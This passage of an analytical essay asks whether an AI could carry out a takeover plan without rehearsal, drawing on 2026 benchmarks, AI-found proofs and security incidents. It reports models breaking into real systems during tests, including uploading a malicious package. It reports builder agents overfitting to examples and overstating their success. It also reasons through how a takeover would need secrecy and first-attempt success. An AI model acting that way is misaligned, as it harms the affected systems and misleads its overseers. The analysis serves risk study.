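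A harness can also turn an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. Many harnesses give the model the whole history of the job at every step, and as that history grows, it looks less like anything the model was trained on. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which stores long material outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the material into pieces and passes them to fresh copies of the model. Each copy then gets a short job of a familiar kind, even if the model was never trained on the whole task.

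Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on versions between 2 and 64 times as long. Without a harness, training often improved the model's scores on short tasks more than its scores on long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, scores on short and long tasks rose roughly together. Where ordinary code could solve the problem, a harness that let the model write code but not call extra copies of itself also worked well. The copies mattered more when every piece of text needed judgement.

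The agents could also apply their training to some new subjects. One learned to classify questions by type and was then tested on recognising spam. Another practised finding texts with similar writing styles and then had to find similar mathematics problems. A third trained on opinions on Twitter and was tested on errors in language models' transcripts. Of the four set-ups, the Recursive Language Model transferred best in all three cases. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen training and test tasks that could be divided up in the same way, so the agents could reuse a familiar plan on the new material.

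They also found that an agent can benefit from rehearsing with stand-ins. They built easier exercises with fake tools and fake replies from the other copies that resembled what the model would see during real tasks. A model trained this way did 26.9% better on average on eight difficult tests and used about half as many tokens. This weakens the premise that an AI can't rehearse a takeover, because practice needn't involve the real task. However, the researchers knew what the real tasks would look like at each step. An AI could invent similar exercises for the routine paperwork in a takeover plan, but would find it much harder to invent a realistic reply from an official who suspected it.

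### How much practice at combining is needed

The two most detailed experiments produced conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning can teach composition from scratch. Before reinforcement learning, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave some copies of their model two-part problems and gave other copies only the separate kinds of problem. All the copies then practised problems with three to five parts. The copies that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, and the others didn't improve at all. But Yuan and colleagues' model learned to nest functions even though it had learned only single functions before reinforcement learning.

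The starting point may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three or more parts. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if every attempt fails. Yuan and colleagues also used a larger model, with 8 billion weights rather than 1.5 billion, and neither study tested which difference mattered. Both results fit the idea that a model needs some practice at combining, starting with combinations it can occasionally manage.

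As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the practice doesn't have to include the combination the model will eventually need. Practice with pairs of functions helped with other pairs, longer chains and even a different puzzle. Companies already give agents this kind of practice when they train them on software projects and other jobs with many dependent steps. The experiments therefore suggest that an AI doesn't have to rehearse a whole task before it can do it. However, success rates fell as tasks grew, sometimes steeply.

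The experiments give much less support to the idea that a model can compensate for a skill it lacks. A takeover plan would be more likely to fail because of a missing skill than because it combined skills in new ways. If the plan needed a skill that ordinary work doesn't teach, such as keeping a long project secret, more office work might not teach it either. Similarly, practice on longer problems made the forwards-only model no better at finding starting numbers.

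## How agents do in environments and jobs new to them

In those experiments, the models learned the rules before they were tested. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent also has to work out the rules, and sometimes what counts as success. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, tests this ability in isolation. Tests built from real jobs are messier but closer to what a takeover plan would involve.

### Games without instructions

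*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Each turn, the player sees the grid and makes one move by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a square. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win.

A game might open with a small blue block, some grey lines and an orange patch. The player presses a key and the block moves left. It stops at the grey lines, so they are probably walls. When it reaches the orange patch, the level ends. On the next level, the patch does nothing until the player has moved the block over a yellow square, which changes its shape. A later level adds a second block that copies the first one's moves. The player has to remember the walls, the patch and the yellow square while working out what the second block is for.

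The real games work the same way. Each has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and the designers made later levels harder by combining what players had learned in earlier ones. The games therefore test composition as well as exploration. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so general knowledge is of little use. The designers treated two games as too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

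Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first visit. So when the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers solved each one.

The score for a level compares the agent's moves with those of people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among first-time players who finished the level, and *a* is the number the agent used. An agent that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%. One that needs five times as many, about the most the foundation allows in its official tests, gets 4%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, with level 6 carrying six times the weight of level 1. Suppose an agent matches people on the first four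 levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many moves on the fifth and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 54%

The final score is the average over all the games. Only moves count, and the game waits while the agent thinks.

### From under 1% to 100%

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its own competition. The public games are easier, and people who build harnesses can study them, so scores on different sets aren't comparable.

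| 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4 |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7 |
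| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI adapter | Semi-private | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 79 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI adapter | Semi-private | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best of the four scores the foundation published at launch. In a six-level game, finishing the easy first level at human efficiency is worth almost 5%, so the models must have failed most first levels or needed far more moves than people. The July scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September scores from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize). In November, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 81.2% for it when the foundation announced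 its annual results in December, and also gave both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. The foundation's policy is to keep scores on public games off its official leaderboard, so the November figures should refer to the semi-private games.

### What the harness contributes

The same model can score 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games, depending on the software around it, called the harness. The standard harness passes the model's written reply, including any notes, to the next turn but discards the reasoning behind it. A model that has worked out why a door opened must therefore write the explanation in its reply or work it out again.

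GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly on the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what improved its results. One setting kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out settings specific to one company so that it can compare models fairly.

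ARC Prize later also began reporting results with such settings, under the name "provider adapter". GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on its level of reasoning effort. Remembering its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra more than thinking harder at each move.

Other harnesses organise the model's work as well as its memory. Zeng and colleagues' Schema has the model write a computer program that expresses its guesses about a game's rules. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened in the game, and the model runs it to plan its moves. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing its weights. The higher score is partly due to retries, because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort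 and kept the better result.

NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% with its harness, AVO, which has a lasting memory and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA built AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips and changed only the tools and the scoring for the games. The agent finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games, using 12% fewer moves than *VISTA* (2026), another harness tested on the same set. If the 30% is Opus 5's official score, it was measured on the harder semi-private games, so part of the increase comes from the switch to the easier public games.

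A perfect score on the public games can also overstate an AI's ability. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying moves recorded from people. In a fairer trial, researchers built harnesses around three public games and the foundation tested them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so a harness designed around some games may be useless on others.

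Astra's result with the adapter avoids this problem because the games weren't public and the adapter contains no advice about playing them. It also indicates what an agent could do in practice better than the standard score does, since a company that uses agents has good reason to let them remember their earlier reasoning.

### A first attempt with room for mistakes

A model plays the semi-private games zero-shot in all three senses, unless a game has leaked. Astra still did better than people who were equally new to the games. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won. The testers now say that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

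In Knoche's examples of quick learning, the model could read what it needed, such as a software manual. Astra had nothing to read and had to learn the rules by acting, so its result is stronger evidence that a trained model can learn quickly in a new environment.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It recorded the positions of objects, the effect of each control and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game. In another trial, where it could run its own code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what it saw. It had not learned this combination of programs from any earlier game.

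However, the games are forgiving. An agent that uses 10% more moves than people still gets 83% of the credit for a level. Some games have an undo key. The same move in the same position always has the same result, and nothing changes while the agent thinks. A win ends the level, so the agent soon knows whether its guess about the goal was right. An AI planning a takeover would have few of these advantages. If a clumsy question made an official suspicious, the AI couldn't take the question back, and it might not find out for weeks.

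ARC Prize acknowledges that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format and fixed goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive but thought the main unanswered question was how robustly it would model new environments. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks and better results where a computer can check the answer.

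The scores are therefore strong evidence against a strict version of the objection, that no AI can do well in a new environment without practicing there. They provide much less evidence about tasks where exploring is dangerous.

### Whether practice on similar games explains the rise

A company could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the hidden games by having a model invent thousands of games with unstated rules, play them, and train on the successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used still pictures, though it doesn't know whether companies did it on purpose. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or named the test, so Gemini had probably been trained on many such puzzles.

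Practice of this kind can help. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. The winning systems had to run offline, so they couldn't use a leading company's model. But their makers had designed them for these games, and they scored far higher than any leading model had on the standard setup in July. People's work in preparing a system can evidently make up for a considerable lack of general ability.

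Schema's result with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that training on similar games isn't the whole explanation. The model scored 13.3% in July, but the result shows that it already had most of the skills the public games needed and lacked a good way to use them. New training between July and November can't explain the gain, because the model's weights didn't change, though Sol may have practised on similar games earlier.

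*DiG-bench* (2026), a test that uses text games, also reports results on separate versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of text in place of the coloured grid. People needed fewer moves than agents in the original games, but not in the text versions. The logic of the two versions differs slightly because some of the puzzles depend on space. Even so, the result suggests that some of the agents' early failures may have come from misreading the picture, not from an inability to discover rules. If so, agents that read pictures better would score higher.

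Companies rarely say what they train on, so it is unclear how much of the remaining rise came from training on similar games. A model trained on such games would have practised discovering rules in general, but not the games in the test, whose designers chose mechanics that overlap little with the public set. This kind of transfer would fit the training experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where a model that practised nesting some functions could then nest others. If such practice explains part of the rise, the conclusion applies to fewer tasks, because developers can automatically generate and score endless puzzle games but not most parts of a takeover plan.

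### Professional work

Jobs are less new to an agent than these games are. An agent asked to edit a film has been trained on text about film editing. But it may never have used the editing program it is given, and it has to complete many steps in sequence without clear feedback after each one.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, collected nearly 1,500 such tasks from 55 fields of work, with help from more than 250 experts. The experts supplied projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. One task is to put a running cheetah from one video into a video of a race. The agent has to follow the animal from frame to frame, cut it out and match its colours to the new scene, using professional software on a virtual computer. The researchers compare the result with the expert's own or with a list of measurable requirements. They published only about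 a tenth of the tasks, so that developers couldn't train on the rest.

When the exam came out in June 2026, the best agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a harness called Codex. It passed fewer than half the tasks in the easiest group and fewer than a tenth in the hardest. Across all the agents tested, the average for the hardest group was below 1%. The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of work done by typing commands, but that skill hadn't carried over to jobs that mixed typed commands with ordinary desktop programs.

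These scores describe models from the first half of 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 were out of date within six months. These scores suggest how hard the work is, but they don't measure what agents could do at the end of the year.

The exam also can't show why an agent failed. An agent passes only if the whole job is right, so one that edited the cheetah perfectly but matched the colours badly would fail along with one that couldn't open the software. Low scores could come from a missing skill, trouble combining skills, or one careless step in a long series. Only trouble combining skills bears directly on the composition argument, and ordinary training would fix a missing skill.

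### Passing the examples and failing the job

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer view of the causes. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents, a job that customers increasingly want done. Ten of the 25 tasks start from scratch. The builder gets a written description of what the customer needs and two example cases. It can test its product on the examples as it works, and receives scores and comments. The researchers then freeze the product and run it on six held-out cases, which include requirements that the description states but the examples leave out.

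For instance, a customer might ask for an agent that translates scientific papers and preserves tables, footnotes and equations, but supply two papers without footnotes. A builder that reads the description carefully will handle footnotes anyway, while one that works only on its score may never notice them.

Five builders each attempted the ten tasks, producing 50 products. Eleven of these scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so the customer could learn almost nothing about a product's quality from an excellent score on the examples.

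Wang and colleagues traced the failures to several habits, including some builders' fitting their products to the examples. One builder had written its two examples into the code. Builders also fitted their work to the examples when they had to improve an existing agent. On a test of everyday assistant tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords in each request to choose from instructions prepared for the kinds of request it had seen. The agent's score rose 59.4 points on the examples and fell 15.1 points on the held-out cases.

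Many products also failed to run. Of 270 recorded runs on held-out cases, 157 failed basic checks, nearly always because the program crashed or took too long. An AI judge that read the code did not foresee these failures. Excluding the weakest builder, it gave products that later scored zero an average quality mark of 44.2, and the others 45.8. Builders also sometimes wrongly claimed to have finished. Six of their 42 final reports on new agents contradicted their own records, and all six overstated the builder's success.

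Getting more examples from the customer had a limited effect. In an experiment with two of the tasks, going from no examples to two raised the average score by about 30 points, but going from two to four brought no improvement on one task and cut the score by more than half on the other. When the researchers rebuilt all ten agents with two and a half times as long for each case, the rebuilt agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the held-out cases, a smaller gap than before but still a large one.

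These results support Reed's warning about practising for a score. The builders used the feedback they had and learned how to satisfy it. An AI that rehearsed parts of a takeover plan against a few stand-ins could make the same mistake, and would then begin the real attempt with false confidence. Builders might avoid this with better habits, for example by writing extra cases of their own from the description. When the researchers told builders to do this, the average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, though chance could explain the rise, and it barely changed on the other.

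AgentSWE differs from ARC-AGI-3 mostly in feedback. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent learns something from every move about the game it has to win. The builders in AgentSWE saw only a small part of what their customers wanted, and they could not repair the product after the real cases arrived. An agent that maintained its own product could have noticed the first missing footnote and fixed it. Wang and colleagues also tested models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-6 Astra, so newer builders may do better.

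### Thirty hours on an island

An experiment at MIT suggests that practice beforehand adds a good deal even if agents can already learn on arrival. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents without a task for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw things. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored.

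Every hour the researchers restored the island to its original state and started a fresh session. The agents kept only their files, where they recorded what had happened and what they had learned. The model's weights stayed the same. The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and spelled out words. Most of them found that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes.

The researchers then gave each agent four goals it hadn't known about in advance, with an hour for each, and compared it with 13 identical agents that had never seen the island.

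| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put as many objects as possible on the highest peak | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto that peak without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

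Twelve cubes make only two towers of five, so the first goal favoured agents that knew a trick for getting more. To check that the notes were responsible, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the trick from one agent's files. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals didn't change.

Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher if the thrower lets go in the middle of a jump. The researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed this. One of these agents normally took a minute to land a block on the peak, but it took 19 minutes without its notes on the technique.

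While exploring, the agents also learned things that weren't true. One wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. It then built poor towers, and did better after the researchers deleted the note. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never got onto one, in 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. In the tallest-tower test, two of the experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. An agent that practises alone has nobody to correct its mistakes, so it can keep relying on a wrong note.

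The experiment partly supports the objection, because agents that had spent time on the island usually did better than equally able agents that hadn't, even when the model could explore as it went. But none of the agents had practised the four goals. They had learned about the island, and that knowledge helped with goals they were given only later. An AI that works in offices, banks or government departments could gain the same sort of knowledge about them without ever rehearsing a takeover.

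How an agent keeps its experience affects how much it gains from it. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gives agents repeated tries at unfamiliar games. In one, about surviving as a castaway, Claude Opus 5 reached an average best score of 99.4 in the Claude Code harness, but only 39.3 in a much simpler one. Since the model was the same, the harness must have accounted for most of the difference, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

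Practice on the island was also unusually safe because the island, unlike a bank or a ministry, could be reset. One agent threw the ring into the sea and lost it for the rest of the session, but the ring was back at the next reset.

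## New mathematical proofs and unplanned entry into real computer systems

A failed proof, like the ring that the agent lost in the sea, does little lasting harm, since anyone can try the problem again. But unlike the island's goals, an open problem in mathematics has never been solved, so the training data contains no solution for a model to copy. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems. That same year, several companies' models broke into real computer systems during security tests, though the companies had not planned for them to do so. Unlike the proofs, these intrusions relied on a familiar skill.

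### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. When *s* is a complex number with a real part above 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other value of *s* except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if Riemann was right, the usual formula for estimating this number is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million.

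Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Few people expected it. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), forecasts on Metaculus had put a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

Anthropic had reported in August that Claude tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a partial result along the way. One copy of Claude had given parts of the job to others. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the transcript of one of these copies, which worked alone for about three and a half hours. The coordinating copy had told it to develop an idea about zeros that might lie off the line. When that idea led nowhere, it used the same mathematical object in a different way and reached a result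 by a route that its instructions hadn't suggested. Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, which Alpöge and a colleague did.

On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, starts with an idea from that release and ends on 16 November. The successful attempt therefore took about six weeks and built on another company's work.

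Alpöge contributed a good deal himself. He wrote in his announcement that he had been combining two quite different ideas from a simpler problem, and that he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he said, Claude "far outpaced" him and made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including how many times to repeat a transformation that the argument depends on. So a person did some of the combining that, under the composition argument, a model would do.

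### Known techniques and new ideas

The quasi-Riemann proof is a clearer example of composition. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that one would need them. It relied partly on techniques that the number theorists Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

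The proof of the full hypothesis seems similar, although mathematicians are still working to understand it. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The five included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and two other proofs found by people. The Riemann proof's steps were spread the most widely, over the equivalent of 12 fields. It also had the highest share of links between fields: in 29% of the cases where one step used another, the two came from different fields.

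Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting, largely from file names. The proof is also extremely long, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. A shorter version might need fewer fields.

Alpöge described one of his two starting ideas as new. The proof apparently uses only existing branches of mathematics but still contains steps that nobody had thought of. This goes further than tests such as Skill-Mix, where the prompt lists the skills to combine. Nobody could have given Claude such a list for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew which techniques would prove it.

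Experts had also overestimated what AI was missing. Zador recalls that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March that solving such a problem would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October, Tao still thought that it needed something beyond current AI. People who believe that a takeover would need an ability AI lacks could be making the same mistake, though no comparable result shows that they are.

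However, Claude already knew mathematics from the published work of every field, and proving one theorem is good preparation for proving another. Only the particular problem was new to it, just as only the opponent is new when a chess professional beats a stranger.

### How many attempts the proofs took

OpenAI's October release lets us estimate how often a model succeeds at problems of this kind. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and claimed results on 372 of them, or about 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of those results were full solutions, which is just under 6% of all the problems tried, and another 27% covered special cases. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems a company chooses.

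*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests the 6% roughly measures how often the model succeeds on its first attempt. The first-attempt rate would be lower if the model tried some problems more than once, and OpenAI published summaries of its attempts for only ten of the proofs, too few to rule this out. An agent can also abandon many approaches within one session before it settles on an answer.

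A 6% success rate is remarkable for problems that had defeated mathematicians, but it would be a poor chance for an AI that could try only one problem and would be shut down if it failed. OpenAI could ignore more than 3,600 failures and publish the successes. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost about the same, the whole project cost $400,000 to $4 million, which a large company can easily afford.

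OpenAI used far more computing on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its proof shows that a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents working at once reached the result in about 88 hours, and that OpenAI puts the cost in the millions of dollars. If every agent worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

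The agents had an indirect advantage too. In the account Willison quotes, OpenAI says it started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved the problem, which it later connected to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work during the project, but such a rumour is still a good reason to spend millions of dollars on a problem. An AI considering a takeover would have no similar sign that any plan could work.

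### How a computer checks a proof

All these attempts were useful because a computer could tell when one had succeeded. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called its kernel accepts or rejects each step. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, far too much for a person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless declared it correct a day after he released it, on four grounds:

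1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, not a similar one.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, on large computers, one checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Finding the proof had taken six weeks.

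Using several checkers guards against a mistake in any one of them. Joachim Breitner, who wrote the faster checker, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of doing the mathematics. He calls this concern theoretical because he hasn't seen an agent try it without being asked. His checker also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

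People still have to make sure the computer is checking the right statement. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the results four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

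A model working in Lean, a program that checks proofs, can make thousands of mistakes and correct each one before anybody sees it. No program can confirm in advance that a takeover plan will work. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can reach a new goal, but little evidence that it could do so in a single attempt without a way to check its work.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Several researchers think this difference is becoming more important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

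Yudkowsky is much more worried about AI, but he made a similar distinction after the Riemann proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he noted includes making better AI. Kapoor and his co-authors also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence.

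A takeover plan would contain both kinds of task. An AI could test software on its own computer as often as it liked, but it could not test in the same way whether a particular official would trust it. It would be even harder to check whether a secret was still safe, because everything might look normal even if investigators were quietly watching.

If the gap between AI's abilities at checkable and open-ended tasks is as wide as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe, an AI could be superhuman at the technical parts of a plan and still handle people badly. Its record in mathematics would then make the whole plan look more likely to succeed than it is. That weakness doesn't have to be permanent, though, because AI could become good enough at both kinds of task even if it improves more slowly at open-ended ones.

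### Intrusions during security tests

Breaking into a computer system is relatively easy to check, since an intruder usually knows quickly whether an attempt has worked. Companies test whether their models can do it, normally on simulated systems where nobody can be harmed. In 2026, some of these tests reached real systems by mistake.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers share code.

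Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents. The assessment did not cover another incident that UK government testers reported.

Other companies had similar problems with their models. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report cases that Meta and Google confirmed.

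### How far the intrusions support the reply

The designers of a security exercise can make sure that it has a solution, but nobody had done this for the real systems that the models entered. The models' success there is direct, real-world evidence of how much of a skill carries over to new surroundings.

The incidents also weaken the premise that an AI can't rehearse any part of a takeover. Reed doubts that simulated practice can prepare an AI for real tasks, but the skills that models use in simulated intrusions evidently worked on real systems too. Computer security may be unusually easy to simulate, though, because a practice system can run the same software as a real one, whereas nobody can copy a person that way.

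On the other hand, the models had practised intrusion, and their testers had told them to do it. They used a known skill in a new setting and didn't have to work out a new kind of plan. In Anthropic's cases, the misconfiguration had also connected them to the internet, so they didn't have to escape from the test first.

The models were trying to complete a test rather than gain power, so they never attempted the later steps of a takeover, such as keeping their access after people noticed and turning it into lasting control. The incidents provide no evidence about how well the models would have done at those steps.

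The models' misunderstanding of their situation counts somewhat against them, because an AI that treated the real world as an exercise would be unlikely to keep a plan secret for long. However, their instructions had told them that they were in a simulation. An AI that had chosen its own goal would not have received that false information and might have been more careful.

A success rate is also hard to calculate from the incidents, because the number of disclosed incidents doesn't show how many accidental connections there were. Four break-ins out of five connections would be much more impressive than four out of five hundred. A successful break-in also may not have been the first attempt, because an intruder can often try again if nobody has noticed the failure.

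These incidents don't show that people would discover every one, because a list of known incidents can't include any that nobody discovered. The models in Anthropic's four cases also weren't trying to hide. Even after an incident is discovered, the news can take time to reach the people affected. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

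## How likely a long plan is to succeed at the first attempt

Breaking into a computer system would be only one step in a takeover plan. An agent can be good at each step and still be unlikely to finish, because every step has to work. Suppose a plan has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, however the other steps went. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

p^n

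An agent that succeeds at each step with probability *p* = 0.99 completes a 40-step plan 67% of the time, while an agent with *p* = 0.95 completes it only 13% of the time. A test that averages scores on single steps, as Skill²-Bench does, would give these agents 99% and 95%, so they would look almost the same.

This calculation treats every mistake as fatal. Let *q* be the share of mistakes that are unrecoverable errors, and suppose the agent repairs the rest. The chance of success is then

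(1 − (1 − p)q)^n

With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.2, the agent still makes a mistake on one step in twenty, but it repairs four out of five mistakes, so its chance of finishing is again 67%. Repairing more mistakes can therefore help a long plan as much as making fewer. In the charity's move to Lisbon, an agent that books the wrong van can book another, but if it closes the old bank account too early, some donors may never set up their payments again.

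An agent can also lose its means of repair. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Its engineers could fix problems from Earth by sending software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. If each of the 40 steps also carried a 1% chance of disabling all later repairs without anyone noticing, the chance of success would fall from 67% to about 55%.

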